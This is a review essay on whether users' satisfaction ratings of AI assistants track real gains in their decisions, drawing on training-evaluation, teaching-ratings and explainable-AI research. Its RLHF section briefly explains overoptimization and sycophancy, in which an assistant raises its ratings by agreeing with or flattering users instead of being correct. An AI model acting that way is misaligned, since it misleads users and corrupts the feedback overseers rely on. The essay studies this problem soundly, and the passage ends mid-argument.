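# Whether users' satisfaction with AI assistance tracks real improvement in their decisions

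## What satisfaction, trust and better decisions mean, and how they are compared

People use AI assistants to help them decide which laptop to buy, whether a rash needs a doctor, or whether a loan applicant is likely to repay. Some are chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Others are narrower systems that recommend one answer, such as "approve" or "reject". The easiest way to find out whether an assistant helps is to ask the person who used it. A thumbs-up button or a short questionnaire costs almost nothing and gives an answer in seconds, whereas it takes months to learn whether a borrower repaid, and often nobody checks.

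Developers compare assistants by their users' ratings, and some train assistants on those ratings. This makes sense to the extent that users give higher ratings to assistants that improve their decisions more. Research on whether they do is hard to interpret, partly because studies use the same words for different measurements.

### Satisfaction, trust, reliance and decision gain

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer. A researcher could take at least four measurements from a session like that.

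A **satisfaction rating** is the user's own report, usually given right after use, of how good, helpful or pleasant the assistance was. These qualities don't always go together, since a person can find an assistant tedious but useful. Timing also matters because users give immediate ratings before they learn how the decision turned out and hindsight ratings afterwards.

**Trust** is the user's stated belief that the assistant is competent or well-meaning. Researchers measure it with questionnaires because it is an attitude, which they can't observe directly. Buçinca and colleagues asked people how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that they trusted the AI to judge how fatty a meal was. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) adopt a definition from earlier work on automation, which describes trust as an expectation that the system will help a person reach their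 goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

**Reliance** is how often a person's final decision follows the AI's advice, regardless of how much they say they trust it. For numerical estimates, researchers can use a finer measure called the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves from their first guess towards the AI's suggestion. If someone first guesses 100, the AI suggests 200 and the person settles on 150, the weight is 0.5 because they moved half the distance. Overreliance means following the advice when it is wrong.

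**Decision gain** is how much better a person decides with the assistance than the same or a comparable person decides without it.

Evaluators of training courses have long distinguished between similar concepts, using Donald Kirkpatrick's four levels, but AI researchers still use the terms loosely. Scharowski and colleagues describe two experiments meant to measure trust. One counted the percentage of cases in which people followed the machine, and the other used a survey scale. By the definitions above, only the second measured trust. Whether people follow advice may not show whether they trust it, since they may follow advice they distrust because they are short of time, or ignore an adviser they trust because they are sure of their own judgement.

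How often people follow an AI's advice also doesn't determine how good their decisions are. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven right and three wrong, to a person who follows seven of them. If the person follows the seven right ones and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten decisions are correct. If the person overrides three right ones, and so follows four right and three wrong, only four decisions are correct. In this example, 70% reliance can therefore produce anywhere from 40% to 100% accuracy. A person who cannot tell good advice from bad, and follows 70% of each, can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% accuracy, which is worse than the 70% they would get by accepting every recommendation.

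### Why gain needs a comparison with people deciding unaided

Suppose people using an assistant get 75% of their decisions right. That figure alone doesn't show whether the assistant helped. It raised their accuracy by 15 percentage points if they would have got 60% right without it, but did harm if they would have got 80%. Steyvers and Kumar, in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, treat unaided performance as the minimum benchmark, so people with AI should do better than people without it, or at least no worse.

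Decision gain, as defined here, is easy to confuse with a stricter benchmark. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, use "human augmentation" for an improvement over the person alone and "synergy" for an improvement over whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. If people alone score 60%, the AI alone 80% and the two together 75%, there is augmentation but no synergy. Decision gain is augmentation. It is the fairer comparison for a satisfaction rating, because a user who rates an assistant as helpful is presumably comparing it with having had no help. It is also lenient because, as Steyvers and Kumar point out, when the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can achieve a decision gain by accepting every recommendation without thought.

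Researchers usually obtain the unaided figure in one of two ways. The first is to assign some participants at random to work without the AI, as Buçinca and colleagues did with one of their groups. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes an organisation in which AI use and performance rise together. This could happen without any help from the AI if more motivated staff adopted the tool, or if something else in the organisation changed at the same time. Even in a randomised trial, the unaided figure can be wrong if members of the unaided group secretly use a chatbot.

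The other way is to have each person decide first, then show the advice, then let them revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, explain why the first answer is useful. When it and the AI's advice are both right, a right final answer doesn't show that the person judged the advice well. The informative cases are those in which the two differ. The gain is the final score minus the first score. If 60 of 100 first decisions are right, and the advice leads people to correct 15 errors and spoil 5 right answers, the final score is 70 and the gain is 10 points. The drawback is that deciding first may change what people do next. They may cling to their first guess, as Schoeffer and colleagues warn, or think harder than they would have if they had seen the advice from the start.

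### What a correlation amounts to

Most studies that compare feelings with results report a correlation, written r, which measures how closely two measures follow a straight-line relation on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, the two rise together exactly along a straight line. At 0 there is no straight-line relation, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises.

Squaring r gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common. For r = .08 the square is .0064, so people's results share less than 1% of their variation with their ratings. For r = .26 it is .068, or about 7%. The value of r also indicates how often, in a random pair of users, the one who gave the higher rating also got the better result. If both measures follow a bell curve, this happens about 53% of the time at r = .08 and about 58% at r = .26, compared with 50% by chance.

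The measured r can also understate the true correlation, because noisy measurement pulls it towards zero. A single question about satisfaction is an imprecise measure, and so is a test of ten decisions. If only 65% of the variation in each measure is real, a true correlation of .40 will show up as .40 × .65 = .26. A low correlation can therefore mean that ratings carry little information about results, or that the study measured one of the two badly. A correlation of any size cannot establish whether one causes the other.

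### Three meanings of "tracks"

The statement that satisfaction tracks decision gain can mean three things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Satisfaction can track better decisions in three senses. It does so *across users* if, among people using the same assistant, those who are more satisfied make better decisions. It does so *across assistants* if users make better decisions with the higher-rated of two assistants. It does so *across training* if users' decisions improve as developers train an assistant to earn higher ratings.

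An invented example shows how satisfaction can track better decisions across users but not across assistants. Half of a group of people, chosen at random, use assistant A, and the other half use assistant B. Each person rates their assistant from 1 to 5. The table divides each assistant's users into thirds by how well they did.

| Users (invented figures) | A: correct decisions | A: mean rating | B: correct decisions | B: mean rating |
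|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest third | 50% | 4.0 | 65% | 3.6 |
| Middle third | 60% | 4.2 | 75% | 3.8 |
| Strongest third | 70% | 4.4 | 85% | 4.0 |
| All users | 60% | 4.2 | 75% | 3.8 |

Within each assistant, accuracy and ratings are perfectly correlated, and ten more points of accuracy goes with a rating 0.2 higher. But a developer who picked the assistant with the higher average rating would pick A, whose users' accuracy is 15 points lower. Someone who pooled all six groups would find a correlation of about −.06 and might wrongly conclude that ratings and results are unrelated. This pattern could arise if A is quick and agreeable, B asks awkward questions, and users of both enjoy doing well.

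The table has no unaided group, so we can't tell from it how much either assistant helped. If similar people get 55% right on their own, A's gain is 5 points and B's is 20. If they get 65%, A makes its users less accurate despite its rating of 4.2. A correlation between rating and accuracy across users can also reflect the skill they already had, because people who are good at the task may both score well and enjoy the session.

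This pattern is closely related to Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population reverses within each of its subgroups. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, give the example of a medicine whose higher doses may be associated with better recovery in the population as a whole but worse recovery among men and among women separately. They warn against assuming that a conclusion at one level holds at another, for example that differences between people also describe changes within a person.

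Online companies face this problem when they use a fast measure, such as clicks, in place of a slow one, such as what a customer spends over several years. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) distinguishes how two measures are related across customers from how the effects of product changes on those measures are related. In the standard example, clickbait, customers who click more may also buy more, but a misleading headline can still raise clicks and lower purchases. Provenzano does not assume that the two relations point in opposite directions, so each company has to check its own experiments. Similarly, choosing between two assistants requires evidence across assistants, which even a strong correlation between satisfaction and decision quality among one assistant's users does not provide.

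### How ratings become a training signal

Training raises the stakes, because developers then use people's judgements to change the assistant as well as to measure it. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In outline, following the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it works like this:

1. Developers collect many prompts and two candidate answers to each.
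2. Human raters pick the answer they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict those choices by giving every answer a score.
4. They then adjust the assistant so that it produces answers with high scores.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual rule for the third step, the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have scores s₁ and s₂, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)). This chance depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% when they are equal, 73% when the first is 1 higher, and 95% when the first is 3 higher. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices raters made. Thumbs-up ratings from ordinary users can be used in the same way, with a model that predicts how likely an answer is to get one.

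None of these steps takes into account what a person goes on to decide. Preferences can still be a good guide. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits RLHF with making language models more helpful and truthful. But preferences record what people liked when they read the answer, and a rater who cannot check an answer can only judge how good it seems.

The general worry is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who formulated it in the 1970s about monetary policy. When people make a measure into a target, it may stop measuring what it did before. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it alongside "overoptimization", in which an assistant's scores keep rising after its answers have stopped getting better. Suppose that a correct answer adds half a point to the average rating, and that agreeing with the user's opinion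 also adds half a point. Before training, higher-rated answers are more often correct, so the rating is a fair measure. Training then rewards correctness and agreement equally, but on a hard question it is much easier to agree than to be correct, so ratings go up even if accuracy doesn't. This failure isn't inevitable, because if only correctness pleased users, the same training would raise both.

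Agreement of that kind is called sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. A practical test is to keep the facts of a question fixed and reverse the opinion that the user expresses. If the assistant's verdict on the same business plan changes from "promising" to "risky" when the user sounds doubtful, the verdict depends on the user's opinion rather than on the plan.

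## Training courses: what trainees' reactions say about their learning

Employers and universities asked people to rate the help they received long before AI assistants existed. At the end of a course, trainees rate it on a form, and some of them later take a test or return to jobs where a supervisor assesses their work. Researchers have compared these ratings with the test scores and supervisors' assessments for decades.

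### Kirkpatrick's four levels

Most research on workplace training uses a scheme that Donald Kirkpatrick published in 1959 and 1960. It sorts the ways of evaluating a course into four levels:

1. Reactions: what trainees say they thought of the course.
2. Learning: what they know or can do when it ends, usually according to a test.
3. Behaviour: what they do differently once they are back at work.
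4. Results: what the organisation gains, such as higher productivity or lower costs.

An evaluator of a course on handling dangerous chemicals could hand out a feedback form, set a quiz, observe a month later whether workers follow the procedures, and count accidents over the following year. Each step takes longer than the one before, and the results of the later ones also depend on factors outside the course, such as whether the supervisor allows time for the procedures.

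Organisations mostly stop at the first level, trainees' reactions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) cites US industry data from the mid-1990s. Companies collected reactions to over 90% of their courses, but tested learning in only about a third and checked behaviour at work in about 10%. They almost never measured results. *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 2003) cites a 2002 industry survey in which 78% of organisations measured reactions, 32% learning, 9% behaviour and 7% results.

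Organisations collect trainees' reactions partly because the forms are cheap, but they also have good reason to care about the reactions themselves. Trainees who dislike a course may warn their colleagues off it. The forms become a problem when a training department uses them to judge whether people learned anything.

The average training course both pleases trainees and teaches them, so it is easy to infer that trainees who liked a course learned from it. Arthur and colleagues pooled 397 results from 162 sources and found that training produced an average improvement of about 0.6 standard deviations on each of Kirkpatrick's levels, which include trainees' reactions and their learning. An improvement of that size would move someone from the middle of a bell curve to ahead of about 73% of the group. But these averages can't show whether the trainees who were most pleased also learned the most.

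### Liking a course and finding it useful

In a 1997 journal article, Alliger and colleagues addressed that question with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies and gives larger ones more weight. They found 34 studies that reported a total of 111 correlations between different measures of the same training.

Their main innovation was to separate affective reactions, which are how much trainees liked the course, from utility reactions, which are how useful trainees judge it to be for their jobs. They grouped studies that had mixed both kinds of question into a single scale separately. They also separated knowledge tests from demonstrations of skill during training, such as role plays. The table gives the average correlations, with the number of correlations behind each in brackets.

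| | Knowledge test right after the course | Skill shown during training | Performance on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective reactions | .02 (11) | .03 (9) | .07 (6) |
| Utility reactions | .26 (6) | .03 (3) | .18 (3) |
| Both kinds mixed in one scale | .14 (6) | .12 (8) | .21 (9) |
| All reactions | .08 (23) | .05 (20) | .13 (18) |
| Knowledge test right after the course | – | .18 (13) | .11 (16) |

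How much trainees liked a course was almost unrelated to how much they knew at the end of it. The overall correlation was .08, and noisy measurement does not explain why it was so low. Alliger and colleagues averaged the reliability of each type of measure, which is roughly the share of its variation that is real. The averages were .82 for affective reactions and .77 for immediate knowledge tests. Correcting for that much noise would raise the correlation only to about .10.

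Utility reactions did better. Trainees' opinions of the course's likely usefulness predicted their job performance at least as well as their test scores did (.18 against .11, in the last column), a result that people who cite this study often leave out. These figures don't support replacing a company's feedback forms with tests if the aim is to predict who will do the job better, although the overall .08 on its own might suggest doing so.

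Alliger and colleagues had not expected this. Their explanation is that trainees can use a new skill at work only if they have learned it and their workplace allows it. A test measures only the learning, but trainees judging whether a course will be useful may also consider what they know about their boss, equipment and workload. Psychologists had also found earlier that specific attitudes predict behaviour better than general ones, and "this will help me do my job" is more specific than "I enjoyed this".

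None of these correlations is large. If we pick two trainees at random, a correlation of .18 means that the one who found the course more useful will also be the better performer about 56% of the time, compared with 54% for the one with the higher test score. The utility figures are also based on very little evidence, with six correlations for knowledge and only three for job performance. The .11 for test scores is based on sixteen, so most of the test results have no matching utility rating from the same trainees. The mixed scales give some support, since they reached .21 across nine correlations, but we can't tell how much of that came from the questions about usefulness.

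Weak correlations could also arise because the two measures cover different things. If a quiz covers how to store a particular solvent and the later performance measure is a supervisor's general opinion of the worker, the two might barely correlate even if the course taught everyone to store solvents perfectly. To check this, Alliger and colleagues coded each measure as close to the content of the training or divergent from it. The average correlation was .16 when both measures were close (45 correlations) and .04 when one was close and the other divergent (42 correlations), a statistically significant difference. However, most of the divergent measures were reaction forms, so this analysis partly repeats the finding that reactions correlate weakly with everything else. It does give a reason for that finding, since a question about whether the trainer was engaging has little to do with the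 content of the training.

### What good reactions do predict

A larger review a decade later, *A review and meta-analysis of the nomological network of trainee reactions* (Sitzmann, Brown and colleagues, 2008), found that affective reactions (liking the training) and utility reactions (finding it useful) did not differ in how closely they were related to learning. This conflicts with the earlier study's gap between .02 and .26, which is the weaker finding because the .26 rests on six correlations. The distinction has more support for performance at work. QIC-WD's *Trainee Reactions*, a 2022 research summary for child-welfare agencies, cites a 2010 meta-analysis in which utility reactions were modestly related to using the training on the job and affective reactions were unrelated to it.

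Sitzmann and colleagues also found that trainees who reacted better to a course gained more motivation over its duration. The standardised coefficient was .51, so a trainee whose reaction was one standard deviation more positive tended to gain about half a standard deviation more in motivation. For self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can do the task, the coefficient was .24. Both figures are well above the .08 that Alliger and colleagues found between reactions of all kinds and immediate test scores, although the second is slightly below their .26 for utility reactions. Greater confidence may also help learning, because QIC-WD notes that confident trainees tend to learn more and to use more of it at work. But a course can leave people keen and confident without teaching them much, and QIC-WD reports that reactions were only modestly related to knowledge straight after training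 and unrelated to knowledge measured later.

The best predictor of a good reaction was the trainer's style, such as making eye contact, calling people by name and telling jokes, with an estimated correlation of .66. The amount of human interaction came next, at .56. Ratings also depended on the trainees themselves, with anxious people giving lower ones. Reaction forms therefore measure something real about the course, but much of what they measure is the trainer's manner.

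### Student ratings of university teachers

The studies of workplace training mostly compare trainees with one another, so they don't show whether people learn more from the higher-rated of two courses. Researchers at universities have studied that question for decades. Nearly all North American universities ask students to rate their teachers, and many use the ratings in decisions about hiring, pay and promotion.

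The best evidence comes from multisection studies. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) describe the ideal design in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*. A large course has many parallel sections with the same syllabus and final exam but different teachers. The university assigns students to sections at random. Students rate their teacher before the exam, and researchers then correlate each section's average rating with its average exam score. If students learn more from highly rated teachers, the sections with the best ratings should get the best exam results.

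In 1981 Peter Cohen averaged 68 studies comparing students' ratings of teaching with how much they learned, and reported a correlation of .43. Later reviews and handbooks for new lecturers repeated the conclusion that ratings are a valid measure of teaching. Clayson (2009), in *Student Evaluations Of Teaching*, found only a small average relationship. According to Uttl and colleagues, Clayson's figure was .33 if every study counted equally and .13 if larger studies counted for more.

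That drop suggests that small studies had inflated the earlier correlations. Multisection studies analyze sections rather than students, so a course with 1,000 students in five sections gives only five data points. With five points, a correlation must exceed about .88 to be statistically significant, whereas with thirty it must exceed only about .36. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to be those with very large correlations. Uttl and colleagues found this pattern in the older reviews, where some of the smallest studies had correlations around .9 and the larger ones had small correlations or none. When they adjusted Cohen's data for study size, his correlation fell from .43 to .27.

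They then collected 97 multisection studies of their own. A 2019 follow-up paper, *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching*, restates the main results. The team estimated what a very large study would find, based on how the results shrink as studies get bigger. The estimate was .12 across all the studies (95% confidence interval .03 to .21) and −.06 among those that adjusted for students' prior knowledge or ability (−.17 to .07).

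Uttl and colleagues conclude that ratings and learning are unrelated. The first estimate does not quite show that, because it is close to Clayson's .13 and its interval excludes zero. The second is better evidence for their view because it comes from studies that adjust for students' ability, and in those the positive correlation disappeared. Universities can rarely assign students to sections at random, and if able students choose popular teachers, those teachers will have better ratings and exam results without teaching any better. Adjusting for ability removes some of this effect.

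The 2019 paper sorts the same 97 studies by their authors' interests. In 15 of them, at least one author worked for or owned an organisation that sold rating systems, and these had an average correlation of .58. The 43 studies with no known conflict of interest averaged .06. Studies by university administrators averaged .33, and those by staff of evaluation units averaged .25. The paper's title claims more than this comparison can establish. All 15 corporate studies date from before 1981, and the largest had 31 sections. Early studies averaged .31, compared with .06 for those from 1981 onwards. Commercial interest, age and small size occurred together so often that it is hard to say how much each contributed.

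Newer work has mostly reached similar conclusions. Kreitzer and Sweet-Cushman (2021), in *Evaluating Student Evaluations of Teaching*, reviewed the literature and also found little or no correlation between ratings and learning. *Student evaluations of teaching do not reflect student learning* covers 160 courses at a veterinary school between 2018 and 2022. Courses with higher ratings gave higher grades (a correlation of .35), but their students did slightly worse on the relevant part of an external exam (−.18). Since the study compares different subjects, some of this could reflect how hard each subject is. Still, anyone who measured learning by course grades would have concluded that ratings reflect learning. This fits Clayson's observation that the more objectively researchers measure learning, the less likely it is to be related to ratings.

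Teachers can also improve their ratings by grading generously, without teaching better. *What Can We Learn from Course Evaluations?*, a guide for staff at the University of Maine at Presque Isle, describes a recent meta-analysis that found no correlation between ratings and students' later performance, and a negative one after controlling for grades. Where schools tied contract renewal to ratings, there was evidence that teachers had inflated their grades, as Goodhart's law would predict.

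Graf (2023), replying to Uttl in *Making Sense of Today's Use of Student Evaluations of Teaching (SET)*, objects to judging teaching by exam results alone, pointing out that good teaching can also mean teaching that engages and motivates students or leaves them satisfied. That is a fair point about what universities should value, and Sitzmann and colleagues' results on motivation give it some support, but it doesn't show that satisfaction is evidence of learning.

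### Classes that taught more but felt worse

In an experiment at Harvard, students gave the better teaching method the lower rating. Their ratings were therefore misleading, whereas a correlation near zero could mean only that ratings are uninformative. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment, which involved 149 students in two introductory physics courses. In the twelfth week of term, the researchers randomly divided each course into two groups for two class meetings. In the first meeting, on static equilibrium, one group had a polished lecture and the other an active class. The groups swapped for the second meeting, on fluids.

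The two kinds of class used the same slides, handouts and sample problems. In the lecture, the instructor solved each problem while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried to solve it in small groups and then saw the same solution. At the end, students in both classes rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and took a twelve-question multiple-choice test. A member of the team who had not seen the teaching materials wrote the test, and the instructors did not see it.

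Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after active classes than after lectures, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. A typical student from an active class would have scored higher than about 68% of the lecture group on the test, while reporting less learning than about 71% of them. The pattern was the same for both topics.

Deslauriers and colleagues think that students mistook the smoothness of the lecture for learning. They interviewed 17 of the students, and 15 said the active classes felt disjointed by comparison. Students who thought the instructor was effective reported 0.51 standard deviations more learning, and in interviews students took "effective" to mean clear, organised and smooth. After accounting for that judgement, the researchers found no significant difference in reported learning between active and passive classes. Feelings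 of learning matched test scores better among students who already knew more physics. Beginners may lack the knowledge to judge their own progress, and so go by how easy the class felt.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Students learn more from active classrooms, but they think they're learning less!* (2023), accepts that students probably did learn more but doubts this explanation. He finds it more plausible that struggling with problems makes students aware of how much they don't know. If so, the lower ratings partly reflected better self-knowledge. Both explanations predict lower ratings from the class that learned more, so the experiment does little to distinguish them. Gelman also thinks the title should have included the words "in Harvard physics classes". One reader of the post calculated that the advantage was about one extra correct answer out of twelve.

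*Study shows students in 'active learning' classrooms learn more than they think* (Reuell, 2019), an article in the university's newspaper, quotes Deslauriers as saying that the feelings and the learning were "strongly anticorrelated". On average, students felt they had learned more with the teaching method that produced less learning. As with the invented assistants A and B, this doesn't show that, within either class, the students who felt they had learned most had learned least.

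The mismatch may also fade with experience. Deslauriers told Reuell that overall course evaluations went up in every Harvard course the team had converted to active learning. In another physics course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start of term explaining why active classes can feel unproductive, and by the end over 65% of students said their view of active learning had improved. The course had no comparison group, so some students' views might have improved anyway. However, *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* still found a gap when students were asked about whole courses instead of single classes. In courses with a lot of group activity, 67.5% felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little.

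A similar experiment at a medical school came out differently. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) adapted the Harvard questions and used the same swap between groups. Its 146 second-year students attended sessions on high blood pressure and on reading electrocardiograms. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the test after interactive sessions, and their feeling of learning was also higher, by 0.56. If the school had relied on students' ratings, it would have chosen the better method.

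The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. The medical students had already done team-based learning in their first year. They also had only a minute or two to discuss each multiple-choice question before the instructor explained the answer, which is probably less frustrating than being stuck on a physics problem. If so, the lower ratings come from confusion rather than from active teaching itself.

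Even at the medical school, where students' ratings favored the method that taught more on average, the ratings gave little indication of which students had benefited. Among students whose first-year grades were in the top half, the interactive format raised the feeling of learning by 0.48 standard deviations but test scores by only 0.05, an effect indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all of the measured benefit went to the bottom half.

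### From courses to AI assistance

An AI user who clicks a thumbs-up is in much the same position as a trainee filling in a feedback form, because both are judging help they have just received before they can know its results. The training research suggests that asking about a specific use, such as whether the advice will help the person choose a suitable laptop, should be more informative than asking about enjoyment. But utility reactions may predict job performance because trainees know the workplace they are going back to, and someone who asks a chatbot about a rash often has no comparable knowledge. That person is closer to the beginners in the physics class, who had to judge their own learning without knowing much physics.

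The multisection studies are the nearest equivalent to choosing between assistants by their average ratings. If the correlation is .12, the more favourable estimate, the higher-rated of two teachers will have the better exam results about 54% of the time. The figure for assistants may or may not be similar, because assistants may differ from one another far more than teachers of the same syllabus.

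The results on effort apply less well to AI assistance. Trainees have to be able to do the task later without the teacher, and struggling with problems helps them learn how. An assistant is often used for only one decision. If its answer is correct and the user follows it, the decision is good even if the user made no effort and learned nothing, so an answer that is easy to read may deserve its high rating. But a wrong answer can be just as easy to read. The classroom findings apply more directly when people use an assistant to learn, as students with AI tutors do, or when they will later have to make similar decisions alone.

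Many decisions made with an AI also follow within minutes of its advice, whereas months can pass between a course and a performance review. So much else affects the review that even knowledge tests correlate with it at only .11. With AI advice, other influences have less time to weaken the relation between ratings and results.

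## Explanations of AI predictions: more trust without more accuracy

An experiment on AI advice can measure both people's trust and the accuracy of their decisions in one twenty-minute session. From about 2020 to 2022, many researchers ran such experiments on explainable AI, systems that give reasons for their recommendations. The systems were mostly predictive models, which pick one answer from a fixed set, or simulations that the researchers programmed to make mistakes on chosen questions.

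Researchers hoped that explanations would help people notice when to ignore the AI. For instance, someone who sees that a recommendation is based on a misread photograph can reject it. Explanations often made people trust an AI more or rate it as more useful, but they seldom made decisions more accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-study in which explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in most experiments.

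### How the experiments work

In the standard design, researchers randomly assign people to make decisions unaided, with the AI's prediction, or with the prediction and an explanation. Comparing either AI group with the unaided group shows how much the assistance improved decisions. Only comparing the two AI groups shows whether the explanation contributed to that improvement.

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) used this design with 300 people. Half used census records to judge whether a person had a high income, and the other half used criminal records to judge whether a defendant had reoffended within two years. Each participant made 50 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right. The explanations were short if-then rules that listed the facts sufficient to produce the AI's prediction.

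On the income task, where the AI was right about 84% of the time, people who saw its predictions did better than people working alone, whether or not they also saw explanations. The two AI groups did not differ significantly. Without the prediction-only group, the researchers could easily have credited the explanations with the whole gain. On the reoffending task, the AI was about 69% accurate and unaided people about 64%, and neither predictions alone nor predictions with explanations made a significant difference.

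Explanations also had no significant effect on how often people followed the AI or how confident they felt. The experiment had only 50 people in each group, and individual scores typically varied by nine or ten points, so it would usually have missed a real accuracy benefit of two or three points.

Participants' accounts of how they made their decisions did not reliably reflect what influenced them. In the AI groups, 80 people described using the data without mentioning the AI, 39 described combining the two, and only 16 said they mainly used or followed the AI. Yet people who happened to get more accurate AI predictions made clearly more accurate decisions.

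### The explanations people preferred

Buçinca and colleagues (2020) used their meal photographs to test whether preference and trust predict how well people do on a real task. Eighteen people judged the fat content of meals unaided, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations. Those 65 tried two versions of the AI, one that listed the main ingredients it had recognised and one that showed four photographs of meals it classed as similar.

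| | Ingredient list | Similar photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean trust (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| People who preferred this version | 63% | 37% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Most people preferred the ingredient lists, and 68% found them more helpful, but they caught more of the AI's errors with the photographs. In one question, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Seeing photographs of fries beside a picture of churros makes that mistake easy to spot, which may be why the photographs worked better.

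But people did slightly better with the lists when the AI was right, and total accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions. The AI was right on three questions out of four, so the rates in the table work out to about 73% correct with the lists and 74% with the photographs. If it had been right only half the time, the same rates would have put the photographs six points ahead. Preferring the lists therefore did little harm in this experiment, but it would do more with a less accurate AI.

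Trust and accuracy were both higher with explanations of either kind than with none. Mean trust was 3.56 with explanations and 3.17 without, and accuracy was 74% and 68%. People working without the AI got 46% right. The six-point difference in accuracy is less certain than the published test suggests, because the test treats about 2,000 answers from only 84 people as independent. However, Buçinca and colleagues report that they repeated the experiment with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

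Preferences also changed with what people were asked to do. In a separate experiment, participants only had to predict the AI's recommendation from its explanation, and 62% preferred the photographs. So did 8 of 11 people who did the real task while thinking aloud. Both procedures push people to study the explanation, whereas someone trying to judge a meal may barely look at it. A developer comparing the same two systems could therefore get opposite preferences by changing what testers are asked to do.

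### Accepting right and wrong answers alike

When an AI is much more accurate than its users, an explanation can raise their accuracy without helping them spot errors. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI had this advantage in earlier experiments that found a benefit from explanations. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 51% right, the AI got 87%, and people with the AI got 75%. Anything that persuaded people to defer to that AI would have improved their scores.

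The researchers therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, and recruited more than 1,600 online workers for three tasks. Two tasks involved judging whether reviews were positive or negative, with beer reviews in one and book reviews in the other. The third used logic questions from a law school admission test. A comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words in the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions. On the review tasks, workers earned five cents for each correct decision and a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they could not do by following the AI blindly.

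On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation scored 88%, so the explanations added nothing to the gain of about seven points from the AI's advice. Each group had about 100 people whose scores varied little, so a hidden benefit of more than about one point is unlikely, which makes this null result more informative than the one from Alufaisan's team. The explanations brought no significant improvement on the other two tasks either. However, explanations might add more to a recommendation shown without its confidence, which the experiment did not test.

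The overall averages hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This is easy to understand for the logic questions, because one of the researchers had written a supporting argument for each choice, including the wrong ones, in the same tone and at similar length. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise those mistakes by themselves, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing such obvious errors.

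People still gave higher ratings to one of the explained versions, in which a person had highlighted phrases in the reviews and written arguments for the logic questions. When the AI was unsure, this version also showed an explanation for a second answer. On beer reviews, 70% of people who used this version agreed that the AI's assistance helped them, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for logic questions. Their decisions were not significantly better on any of the three tasks.

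The researchers had not planned these comparisons of ratings and ran no significance tests on them. Some of the higher ratings may also have been deserved, because the experiment scored only accuracy, and over a quarter of the people who mentioned using the highlighted words said the highlights helped them read the reviews faster.

### Why more acceptance need not mean more accuracy

Suppose an AI gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and explanations persuade a person to accept ten more of its answers.

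| Invented figures | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 70 | 56 | 61 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 30 | 15 | 20 |
| Total accepted | 71 | 81 |
| Correct final decisions | 56 + 15 = 71 | 61 + 10 = 71 |

Five of the ten extra answers are right, which adds five correct decisions. The other five are wrong answers that the person would otherwise have rejected, which removes five correct decisions. The person relies on the AI more and may well report trusting it more, but is no more accurate.

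In general, if the AI's accuracy is p, the change in the person's accuracy on yes-or-no questions is

p × (rise in acceptance of right answers) − (1 − p) × (rise in acceptance of wrong answers).

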